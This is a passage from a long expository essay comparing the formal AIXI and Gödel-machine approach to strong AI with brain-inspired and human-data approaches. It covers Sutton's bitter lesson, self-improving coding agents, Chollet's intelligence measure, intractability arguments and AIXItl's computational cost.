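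- **Go:** researchers spent enormous effort on avoiding search by using human knowledge. Success came about 20 years after chess, from large-scale search and from programs that learned by playing against themselves.
- **Speech recognition:** in a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
- **Computer vision:** early programs looked for edges and simple shapes that their designers had chosen. Neural networks that learn what to look for perform much better.

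Each time, Sutton sees researchers build in their own knowledge, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then stalls, and an opposing approach based on more search and learning eventually overtakes theirs. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing power, but over slightly longer than a typical project they get far more. He concludes that we should build in only the methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

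AIXI fits this advice closely, since it consists of search (planning over possible futures) and learning (the universal prior). But Sutton's essay does not mention AIXI, and the methods that won in his examples came from bottom-up research. His history supports direct construction only if we also assume that programs derived from AIXI improve quickly enough as computers get faster. Schmidhuber himself credits hardware with much of the practical progress of the 1990s and 2000s, when computing became roughly 1,000 times faster per euro each decade. He notes that Kasparov lost to a fast computer running a fairly standard algorithm. His account is consistent with Sutton's, but it attributes little of the progress to the mathematical theory.

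Sutton's lesson also applies to only one way of imitating people. By human knowledge, he means knowledge that researchers put into a program by hand, so his history is evidence against programming in a theory of human thought, as ACT-R does, but not against learning from human data. The speech recognisers he praises learned from huge training sets, and large language models do the same with text. His examples therefore give little support to the claim that strong AI could do without human data (strength 3).

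Sutton's critics object that AI still depends on human knowledge. The roboticist Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that this knowledge has only moved into the design of networks and their training data. People designed the convolutional networks used for images so that an object counts as the same wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose and label the training images. Brooks gives the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says no person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. He argues that collecting enough labelled images to fix it builds in human knowledge just as much as programming a colour-correction step would. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, takes Brooks's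 point to be that none of the successes Sutton cites came from search and learning alone.

Brooks is right about this, but Sutton already lists convolution among the few things that modern vision systems build in. They disagree mainly about whether people's contribution will keep shrinking. The objection is more serious for AIXI, because its formula contains no shortcuts like convolution and a practical version would probably need many.

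Brooks also warned that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, and that this was not a sustainable way to make progress. The companies paid for that training anyway, and it produced the models that Genewein and colleagues consider superhuman in many respects.

Later evidence mostly supports Sutton. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of 20 years of computer-vision papers that found strong adherence to his principles. It also cites a reinforcement learning study in which general techniques for stabilising training did much better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The review is weaker evidence than the study because it shows which methods researchers chose, not how well the alternatives would have done with the same effort. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) agrees that general methods with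 more computing power keep outperforming the alternatives, but asks where the limits are. Sutton's history doesn't show where those limits are, because it covers only problems that turned out to suit search and learning.

### The Gödel machine

Like AIXI, the Gödel machine is an agent with an exact mathematical specification. Schmidhuber (2003) described it in *Gödel Machines* as a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. Unlike AIXI, which needs unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine runs on a particular computer, and its expected reward takes into account the time it spends computing.

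The machine starts with a solver, which acts in the world and can be any existing learning program, and a proof searcher. Its designers also give it axioms, which are statements that its proofs may take for granted. These describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the rewards and costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The machine then works as follows:

1. The solver acts and collects rewards.
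2. Meanwhile, the proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the code and tries to prove theorems about them.
3. It looks for a proof that switching to a rewrite now gives a higher expected reward than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
4. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may change the solver, the proof searcher or both.
5. The new code takes over, and can look for further improvements if it still contains a proof searcher.

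The comparison in step 3 stops the machine from settling for a small improvement too early. Suppose a rewrite would add 5 to the expected total reward, but waiting for a better one would add 8 on average, even after the delay. The required theorem is then false, so if the machine's axioms are consistent, it cannot prove the theorem and keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls every change the machine makes "globally optimal". This means only that the change is better than waiting for whatever else this proof searcher might find, given these axioms and this definition of reward.

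In one of his examples, the solver is AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that needs an extremely long setup phase before it acts. The environment gives a reward whenever the machine presses a lever. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that interrupting the setup to start pressing is better, so the machine replaces its solver.

Most useful changes are much harder to justify with a proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time has to ignore some good rewrites. A real machine must also ignore any that it can't prove useful in the time available. Schmidhuber replies that without a proof, "humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because people often improve things by trying a change and seeing whether it works. His own earlier learning programs also modified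 themselves without proofs, checked from time to time whether rewards were coming in faster, and undid the changes that had not helped.

### Testing in place of proof

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version remained out of reach until powerful agents based on large language models arrived. The best-known system of this kind, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), rewrites itself and then tests whether the new version is better, instead of requiring a proof that it is.

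They explain why proof was hopeless with the example of giving a programming agent an extra tool. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on the task and how the agent's language model was trained. A better theorem prover alone would not solve this problem, because nobody can write down axioms from which the tool's effect would follow.

Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent, which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could run commands and edit files. In each round, their system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied its own test logs, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if its score had fallen.

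After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of work on existing software, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had found improvements such as viewing part of a file at a time and having a language model choose the best of several attempts.

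Two comparisons show that the design mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, improved agents could not use their new skills to improve their successors, and progress soon slowed. When each agent built only on the latest version, a bad change made later progress harder. The archive avoided this problem, and two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

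The result provides little evidence about the formal approach, however. The language model, which had learned from human text and code, stayed the same throughout, and the system could not alter its own rules for choosing agents. It changed only the tools and procedures around the model. These changes also helped when the model was replaced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. But without the proof there is no guarantee that a change is the best one, or even that it will help on tasks outside the test.

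Later systems extend the idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants as well as its own score. Another system, Hyperagents, can also edit its own self-modification procedure, which brings it closer to Schmidhuber's idea of a program with no fixed parts.

### What would follow if the premises were true

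If every premise in this case is true, strong AI is possible without copying people, and engineers can use AIXI as an exact ideal to aim at. The premises don't establish how much computation a good enough approximation needs. Legg accepts that machines more intelligent than people could be possible in principle but beyond our ability to build. In 2008 he listed eight attempts to scale down AIXI or related theories, including the Gödel machine, and judged that none came close to the power of the originals. A breakthrough might change that, but he could see little way to estimate how likely one was or whether existing computers would be fast enough to use it. In 2012 Hutter was confident that the theory would continue to progress, but called the rate of progress "virtually impossible to predict".

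## The case for copying or learning from human minds

The main reason for starting from the human mind is that brains already run it on about 25 watts, whereas nobody has shown that a good approximation of AIXI would fit into a computer that people could build. Some critics add that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because it ignores the limits that every real thinker faces.

### The brain as an existence proof

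Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) argued in *Artificial General Intelligence* that simulating a human brain exactly, down to its atoms, would be an "almost sure way" to create general intelligence. People are arrangements of atoms that display general intelligence, so the remaining work is to measure one arrangement and reproduce it in a computer. They thought this might become possible between 2030 and 2050 if scanners and computers kept improving, though they warned that such projections are very risky.

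The argument assumes that a computer can simulate everything in the brain that matters for thought. The physicist Roger Penrose contends instead that general intelligence needs physics that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Goertzel and Pennachin see no convincing evidence for this. If Penrose were right, it would also be a problem for the formal approach, because AIXI considers only computable environments.

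Supporters of the formal approach can accept the brain as proof that strong AI can run on limited computing power, and still deny that copying the brain is the easiest way to build it. They can also point out that the brain is rather specialised. Goertzel and Pennachin themselves note that much of human intelligence deals with situations that mattered in our evolution, such as social life, vision and movement. For example, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation.

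Goertzel and Pennachin guess that any general intelligence with similarly limited resources would also need specialised parts, so they don't regard this specialisation as a defect. If they are right, AIXI's formula leaves out much of what makes intelligence feasible with limited resources.

### What each way of copying people requires

The more loosely engineers copy the brain, the less its existence assures them that the copy will be intelligent. Looser copies need fewer measurements of the brain but more understanding of how it works. An atom-by-atom copy should work even if nobody understands it. A simulation of neurons works only if nothing smaller matters, and a program that follows a psychological theory works only if the theory is right.

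Whole brain emulation means running a detailed simulation of a particular brain. It needs a wiring map, the properties of the cells, and knowledge of how much detail is enough. The fly model built by Shiu and colleagues predicted feeding movements using the same simple rule for every neuron, so a coarse model may be enough for reflexes. But the connections in that model did not change with experience. A simulated person who could not form new memories would fall short of strong AI, so an emulation also needs the rules by which experience changes a brain.

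Neuroscience-inspired design copies principles of how brains work instead of a particular brain. Goertzel and Pennachin describe two that Stephen Grossberg identified by modelling perception, attention and learning. One is that separate processing streams compute complementary information. In vision, for example, one stream learns to recognise what an object is and another learns where it is. The other is that the layers of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, pass signals up, down and sideways. Grossberg's models cover parts of a mind, and nobody has combined them into a whole one. Designers using this approach must know which features of the brain produce intelligence and which are incidental.

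*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes the brain as one type of universal learning machine, a general computer combined with a universal learning algorithm. If this is correct, engineers could copy the algorithm and let the system learn most of the rest from experience. Neuroscientists and supporters of the formal approach would then be looking for much the same thing.

Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar need a theory of the main mental processes and how they work together. Engadget's *The evolution of cognitive architecture will deliver human-like AI* reports that some of their designers have proposed a shared "Standard Model of the Mind" for machines whose structures and processes closely resemble human cognition. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) thinks that researchers understand the key processes of human intelligence fairly well but have no clear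 picture of how the brain handles the nested abstractions in mathematics and complicated sentences, an ability he says strong AI would certainly need.

Training on human text requires the least understanding of people. Developers need a great deal of text and a learning method that can extract abilities from it, but they don't need to know how the writers' minds worked. The fact that a brain can write the text gives them little assurance that a network can learn to think by reading it. *The New Associationism* (2026), which defends AI as a possible model of human learning, still lists large differences: AI systems train on far more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological counterpart, and make mistakes that people don't.

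Goertzel argued in 2023 that language models can do many tasks, but only ones that people have already demonstrated on the internet. People, by contrast, keep inventing new tasks. Later results make this limit look less firm. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow that a model could not have copied, because nobody had published it.

### Goertzel on designs for unlimited computing

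Goertzel (2014), in a survey also called *Artificial General Intelligence*, sorts designs for general intelligence into symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist. Universalists start with an algorithm that would be extremely intelligent if it had an unrealistic amount of computing power, and treat practical systems as specialised versions of it. AIXI is the leading example. Goertzel objects that a design that assumes unlimited resources may be little help in designing systems with limited resources.

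Goertzel and Pennachin describe AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, as searching all programs up to a certain length, evaluating each one and running the best. A real computer can try only a tiny fraction of those programs, so most of the engineer's work is deciding which ones to ignore. The definition doesn't include a method for choosing them, because an agent that can try every program doesn't need one.

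By 2023, Arthur Franz had shown that several practical machine learning methods are special cases of the kind of program search that AIXI uses. Goertzel considered this progress, but still a long way from a practical design for general intelligence. He added that any approximation clever enough to make the universalist approach work would be a new approach in its own right. This is a serious problem for direct construction (strength 1), because if someone did build strong AI by approximating AIXI, nearly all of the success might be due to the approximations. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) similarly describes definitions like AIXI as useful theoretical sounding boards that suggest no tractable way to build what they define.

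According to notes on one of his talks by a mailing-list member called Jan, Hutter's reply is to define intelligence without limits first, because intelligence with limits is hard to define, and then approximate that definition. The notes include a comparison with the universal Turing machine, which also has unlimited time and memory. This comparison is too favorable to AIXI, because a laptop behaves exactly like a universal Turing machine until it runs out of memory, whereas no existing machine behaves like AIXI even for a short time.

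Goertzel and Pennachin concede that if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, Hutter's work shows that creating it is basically a matter of saving computing time and memory, with no mysterious ingredient missing. They therefore agree with Hutter on what remains to be done, but disagree about how much his formula helps with it.

Not all of Goertzel's forecasts have held up. He once wrote that no one had shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language processing from a purely neural system. In 2023 he withdrew part of this, because language models handle complex language well.

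### Wang on intelligence with limited resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang goes further and disputes that AIXI is intelligent at all. Goertzel and Pennachin summarise his definition of intelligence as the ability to work and adapt to the environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system in this sense has limited computing power and memory. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and all have deadlines. The system must make guesses that may be wrong, accept new information even if it conflicts with its existing beliefs, and reorganise its memory to save time and space.

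A paramedic works under all these conditions. She may have two minutes and an incomplete medical history, so much of her skill lies in knowing what to check and what to leave. AIXI never faces this choice, because it can consider every hypothesis before it acts. On Wang's view, the theory of AIXI is therefore about a different subject, just as a theory of shopping with unlimited money would not be a theory of budgeting.

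AIXI meets half of Wang's definition. It starts with almost no knowledge of its environment and has to learn from experience, so its knowledge is insufficient, but its resources are unlimited. The Legg-Hutter measure also ignores limits on resources. As *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out, two agents that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation.

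Goertzel and Pennachin find it odd to call AIXI unintelligent when it can solve any problem at least as well as any real system. They propose the term "efficient intelligence" for achieving intelligence with very limited resources. In their example, a program that scores 500 on an intelligence test while running on 5,000 machines is more intelligent, but less efficiently intelligent, than one that scores 100 on a single machine.

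That settles the argument over the word, but it doesn't help the formal approach produce strong AI, because any real machine will have finite memory and limited time to answer. Wang is right that these limits are central to the engineering problem. A mathematical theory can include them, though. A Gödel machine takes its own computing time into account, and Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) suggests making low use of time, memory or energy part of an agent's goals. Wang's objection therefore applies to AIXI but doesn't rule out other formal definitions.

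### Chollet on skill, knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill. They can program in the answers or supply enormous amounts of training data, and the resulting system may be unable to learn anything else. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without some weights for the value of each task and the level of skill, his measure has this form:

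intelligence = the average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, and both start with 10 units of prior knowledge. The first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 90. Priors and experience add up to 20 for the first program and 100 for the second, so the first scores five times as high.

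To compare machines fairly with people, Chollet wants tests to rely only on knowledge that humans have at birth or acquire very early: that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. He thinks that human intelligence is specialised. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding a long one. An earlier paper, *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), proposed giving machines similar human abilities, so that they would recognise objects and agents, build causal models, and learn from as little data as people need.

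The Legg-Hutter measure counts reward and ignores how much knowledge an agent's designers supplied, so Chollet's criticism applies to it. But in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that also suited machines very different from humans, and human priors are a strange standard for such machines. Chollet's standard suits strong AI better, because strong AI has to match people at what people do.

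Chollet's measure counts against AIXI itself less than it first appears to. It uses the same mathematics of program length as Solomonoff and Hutter, and it does not count computing time. AIXI has few priors, and Solomonoff's theorem shows that universal prediction needs very little data. The difficulty comes when AIXI has to act, because it can spend a very long time trying things out.

*Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012), a paper from the formal side, accepts this. It says that even an optimal universal agent would have to carry out too many actions in the real world before it knew enough to improve itself. It proposes adding cognitive functions suited to our world to a small universal core. These would amount to such a "huge bias" that the core might be almost invisible. This is a reasonable reply to Chollet, but it is a large concession, because most of the finished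 machine would come from knowledge of the real world or of human cognition, and only a little from the formula.

### Is human cognition too hard to learn?

Cognitive architectures are practical only if researchers can work out the mental processes behind human behaviour. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes a proof by Patricia Rich and colleagues that this is intractable, and in some cases uncomputable, even with complete and error-free observations. "Intractable" means that no program can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Like researchers who approximate AIXI, researchers who study minds therefore have no general procedure that is sure to succeed and have to rely on good guesses.

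Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a similar argument against learning human cognition from data. Their proof works by showing that a fast learner could also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution:

1. They define the learning task. A learner sees examples of situations and of what a person might do in them. It must produce a program, below some maximum size, that behaves acceptably in new situations a little more often than random guessing would. If 10 of 100 possible responses are acceptable, guessing succeeds 10% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better.
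2. They take a known problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It consists of examples with yes-or-no answers. Either some program below the size limit gets every answer right, or no such program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The task is to find out which. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.
3. They suppose that a fast learner exists, and give it the Perfect-vs-Chance examples as if they were situations and human responses. They then test the program it produces on fresh examples. If the program clearly beats chance, the answer is "perfect". If repeated attempts all fail, the answer is almost certainly "chance".
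4. The fast learner would thus solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that this is impossible, so they conclude that no such learner exists.

The theorem requires very little of the learner, which makes the result look powerful. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys" that look like human minds, and that researchers should use AI as a tool for building theories of cognition.

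The weak point is step 3. Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects that the proof replaces human behaviour with examples from an arbitrary source. The proof shows that no fast learner can handle every possible source, including those that produce the hardest puzzles. Human behaviour is one highly structured source, and the proof does not establish that it is among the hard ones. To repair the argument, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for which patterns a given learning system learns easily. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, includes a similar restriction when it states that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

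Guerzhoy's objection to the intractability proof succeeds because the proof uses no facts about human cognition. The same reasoning would rule out learning to recognise handwritten digits, which programs have done well since the 1990s. He does not claim to have proved that learning human cognition is tractable, and it might still be intractable for some other reason. The proof also does not apply to whole brain emulation, which copies a brain's structure instead of inferring it from behaviour.

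The same theorem is a greater problem for the formal approach. Perfect-vs-Chance is the problem of deciding whether a short program explains the data, and AIXI's predictions depend on finding such programs. Someone who trains a network on human behaviour can hope that it is one of the easier cases. But AIXI is meant to succeed in every computable environment, so its approximations must give up some of that generality and rely on our world being one of the easier ones.

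## How much computing power the approach would need

Since no program can compute AIXI exactly, Hutter designed AIXItl, a limited version that can be computed. The amount of computation it needs doubles with every bit added to the maximum length of the programs it considers. With a maximum of only 50 bytes, choosing a single action would take more operations than the universe could have performed in its entire history. Whether a better method could avoid this doubling depends partly on an unsolved problem in mathematics.

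### Why AIXI is uncomputable

The difficulty comes from the sum over programs that AIXI uses to assign a probability to a percept. Turing's result implies that no general test can determine whether a program that is still running will ever produce that percept, so nobody can be sure that the sum is complete.

A computer can still approximate the sum by running all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight when it outputs the percept. The total never falls, and it eventually comes as close to the true value as you like. But AIXI's predictions are ratios of two such totals, so the estimates can rise or fall. Say a 5-bit program takes 100 steps to predict a green lamp, and a 3-bit program takes a trillion steps to predict a red one. For nearly all of that time, the computer's estimate for green is 100%. When the 3-bit program finishes, it adds a weight of 1/8,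 against 1/32 for the other, and the estimate for red jumps to 80%.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine it uses. They assumed that some program could compute AIXI's policy, and derived a contradiction:

1. If such a program exists, an environment can run it to find out what AIXI would do. This environment pays nothing while the agent does what AIXI would do. After the first deviation, it pays the maximum reward for ever.
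2. AIXI never deviates from its own policy, so in this environment it never earns anything. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, so the reward it expects falls towards zero.
3. The environment is computable, so AIXI gave it some positive weight at the start, say one in a million. The environment has fitted every observation since, so its weight has not fallen. The expected reward for deviating is therefore always at least a millionth of the maximum.
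4. Eventually the reward that AIXI expects from its own policy falls below a millionth of the maximum. Deviating is then better, but AIXI's policy is by definition the best one available, which is a contradiction.

They also asked how closely a program could approach AIXI if it had unlimited time, and found two obstacles. The first is that a program refining its estimates can never confirm that two actions have exactly equal expected rewards, because a difference might appear in the next decimal place. The program can instead accept any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best, and that margin can shrink toward zero as the agent gets older.

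The other obstacle arises when AIXI has no fixed lifetime. Some programs stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also describes this gap. Leike and Hutter interpret it as a chance that the environment ends. Hutter's original formula for an unlimited lifetime counted rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original formula, AIXI would choose the second action, because the reward of 1 comes in a future that ends and so isn't counted.

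That formula is also harder to approximate. On some universal machines, no program can approach even a nearly optimal policy. Leike and Hutter replaced the formula with one that counts every reward the agent receives, and proved that a nearly optimal version of AIXI is then limit-computable on every universal machine. Hutter's description of AIXI as limit-computable therefore holds for nearly optimal versions, but not for AIXI as he first defined it.

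This result matters because, they argue, an ideal that no program can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research. But the result doesn't limit how long a program can take to get close to AIXI, so the program may give the wrong answer for a trillion steps, as in the lamp example.

### How AIXItl works

One way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula but include only environment programs of at most l bits that finish within t steps. Hutter considered this and rejected it, because the agent still has to examine every possible future. With 10 actions and 10 percepts, a plan that looks 20 cycles ahead has 100^20, or 10^40, branches. In chess, such an agent would play about as well as a program that searches the whole tree of moves without shortcuts, which plays very badly in any reasonable amount of time.

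AIXItl searches directly for a good policy among programs that read the history so far and output the next action. These programs can use any method, so one of them might be an excellent chess program. Each program also outputs a rating, which estimates the reward the agent will collect on average, under the universal prior, if it follows that program from now on. The true value is uncomputable, so AIXItl can't check a rating against it. Instead, it accepts only programs with a proof that their ratings are never too high.

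The designers choose three limits: the program length l, the time t per action, and a maximum length for proofs. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. It writes down every possible string of the maximum proof length. It keeps the strings that are valid proofs that some program's ratings are never too high, along with the programs they are about.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. It modifies the others so that a program that has not answered after t steps stops and gets a rating of zero. This completes the set-up.
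4. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. It takes the action suggested by the program with the highest rating.
6. It receives a percept and goes back to step 4.

Suppose program A suggests pulling the left lever with a rating of 3, program B suggests pulling the right lever with a rating of 5, and program C suggests kicking the box with a rating of 100. Only A and B have proofs, so AIXItl pulls the right lever. Without the proofs, it would follow whichever program output the largest number.

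Suitable programs exist. One could simulate possible environments for a fixed time and count only the reward it has confirmed. Its ratings would never be too high, because the weights it adds up approach their true values from below. With more time, such ratings come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected reward.

There are about 2^l programs of l bits, and each can use t steps, so the time per action is of the order of t × 2^l. The set-up takes time of the order of p² × 2^p, where p is the maximum proof length in bits, because there are 2^p strings to check and each check takes time proportional to p². The set-up happens only once, but it normally takes far more time, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

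### What the guarantee requires

Hutter proved that in every situation, the rating behind AIXItl's action is at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. If some program of l bits that takes t steps per action is as capable as a person, and a short enough proof supports its ratings, AIXItl should be as capable. Hutter points out that all of AI research assumes that an intelligent program of reasonable size and speed exists. AIXItl would find such a program without anyone knowing how the program works. AIXItl's own code is very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits.

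The condition about ratings seriously restricts which programs AIXItl can use. A strong chess player often finds a good move without being able to prove that it wins. A program that worked this way would have low provable ratings, so AIXItl would ignore it. Hutter doubts that a highly capable program could choose well without being able to justify its choices at all, but he accepts that the justification may not lead to a provable rating in a reasonable time. Nobody knows how to prove such ratings for a large neural network, so today's best programs would probably fail this condition.

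Another difficulty is that the highest rating can come from a different program in each cycle, so one program often has to continue another's plan. This is hard in the middle of a chess game but easy between games. There may also be good programs whose ratings are never too high, but for which no proof of this exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that whether AIXItl's behaviour approaches AIXI's as the limits grow depends on the strength of its proof system.

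### The numbers

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since it began. With a program length of 400 bits, AIXItl would need 2^400 operations, or about 2.6 × 10^120, to choose one action, even if each program took only one step. That exceeds Lloyd's limit on operations without counting the set-up.

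Four hundred bits is 50 bytes, enough to store 50 characters of plain text. For programs of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the factor is about 10^2408. If the proofs are 10,000 bits long, the set-up has to check about 10^3010 strings.

Even if only one string in a billion were a working program and AIXItl could skip the rest, it would still have to run about 2^7970 of the 2^8000 strings that are 8,000 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so if computers doubled in speed every two years, AIXItl could handle programs one byte longer every 16 years.

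It is unclear how long the program would have to be. It could learn from its history and store what it learned, so it would need only a good enough way of learning, not everything an educated adult knows. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, which puts a rough upper limit of 750 million bytes on the information people inherit. Much of this has nothing to do with learning, but even if only 0.0001% were relevant, those 750 bytes would be far too many for AIXItl.

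### Cheaper searches and what they give up

Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, needs no proofs but works only on problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, which can be checked by multiplying them together. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as running all programs in parallel and giving each program of l bits a share of 2^(−l) of the computing time. The search checks each answer and stops at the first correct one. If an l-bit program can solve the problem, the search takes at most 2^l times as long as running that program and checking its answer.

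This factor is about a million for a 20-bit program, which a computer can manage, but for a 400-bit program the search is as hopeless as before. An agent also has no quick way to check whether an action was the best one for the rest of its life, and Hutter lists reinforcement learning among the problems that don't fit Levin search.

In the same paper, Hutter got rid of the multiplying factor of 2^l. His algorithm starts with an exact specification of a problem and divides its computing time among three processes. One uses 10% of the time to look for proofs that some program meets the specification and finishes within a certain time limit. Another uses 10% to work out what these time limits are for the input in question. The third uses the remaining 80% to run whichever program currently has the lowest limit. If p is any program with the required proofs, the total time for an input x satisfies

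total time ≤ 5 × (p's time limit for x) + d × (time to work out that limit) + c

where d and c do not depend on x. Multiplying two large tables of n × n numbers, for example, takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. Suppose that a much faster method exists, needing about n² log n steps, and that nobody has discovered it. Hutter's algorithm would find it and, for large enough tables, take little more than five times as long as the new method.

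The table would have to be very large. The constant c contains the factor 2 to the power of the proof's length, so for a proof of 1,000 bits it is more than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants. He says the same idea could remove AIXItl's factor of 2^l, but only by adding an even larger constant to the running time. The algorithm also doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and most people would describe building strong AI as one.

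A speed prior changes which hypotheses count. The universal prior gives a program of ℓ bits the same weight whether it runs for a second or a billion years. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a prior that divides this weight by the running time:

weight = 2^(−ℓ) ÷ (number of steps the program takes)

Doubling a program's running time therefore reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has the same weight as a 20-bit program that takes one step.

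This prior predicts poorly when the data take very long to generate. The loss is small for sequences that are quick to compute, which Legg had already suggested researchers should concentrate on. If the data follow a definite rule that is quick to compute, the number of mistakes grows at most with the logarithm of the amount of data, so the limit for a million observations is about twice the limit for a thousand. Solomonoff's predictor does better, because its total number of mistakes on such data never exceeds a fixed limit.

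The approach still needs an enormous amount of computation. In general, the time needed to compute this prior grows doubly exponentially with the length of the data, meaning as 2 to a power that itself grows exponentially. An earlier speed prior by Schmidhuber, which penalises long programs more heavily, takes exponential time in general. On data that a program can generate quickly, it takes only polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the length of the data. But Filan and colleagues could not show that it predicts noisy data well. Even on data that is quick to generate, the computation takes about 2^ℓ times an ℓ-bit program's own running time to finish running that program, so an equally large exponential factor remains as a constant that doesn't grow with the data.

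### Is the exponential factor unavoidable?

All these methods try programs more or less blindly, and it might be possible to find a good program without doing so. If the task is to find a program of at most l bits that prints some given data within t steps, a proposed program can be checked quickly by running it. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, where "quickly" means in polynomial time.

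If P equals NP, a computer could build the program one bit at a time. It would check whether any suitable program begins with 0, and if none does, the first bit must be 1. It would then do the same for the second bit, and so on. For a program of 8,000 bits, this takes about 8,000 checks instead of 2^8000 trials, although each check might still take a long time. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

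Efficient universal prediction may be possible under a weaker assumption than P = NP. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) assumed only that a program can quickly estimate the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of data, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the data within a given time. From this they constructed a predictor for any data source that a short, fast program could simulate. The predictor's running time is polynomial in the source's running time.

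The method also learns from a reasonable amount of data. One version needs on the order of s ÷ (ε² × δ) observations, where s is the length in bits of the program behind the data, ε is the error allowed in each prediction, and δ is the share of steps at which the predictor may do worse. This number grows in proportion to the length of the program, not exponentially. For an 8,000-bit program, with ε and δ both at 0.1, it is about 8 million, ignoring a constant factor.

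The assumption is probably false, however, because it conflicts with modern cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large prime numbers is probably an example, since it is quick but recovering the primes from their product seems to take far longer. In 1990 Levin and Russell Impagliazzo suggested that efficient universal prediction is possible only if one-way functions do not exist, but they left out most of the details. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, connected one-way functions to the difficulty of estimating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity for typical data. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, then worked out Impagliazzo and Levin's idea, showing that universal prediction of typical sources is efficient if and only if one-way functions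 do not exist.

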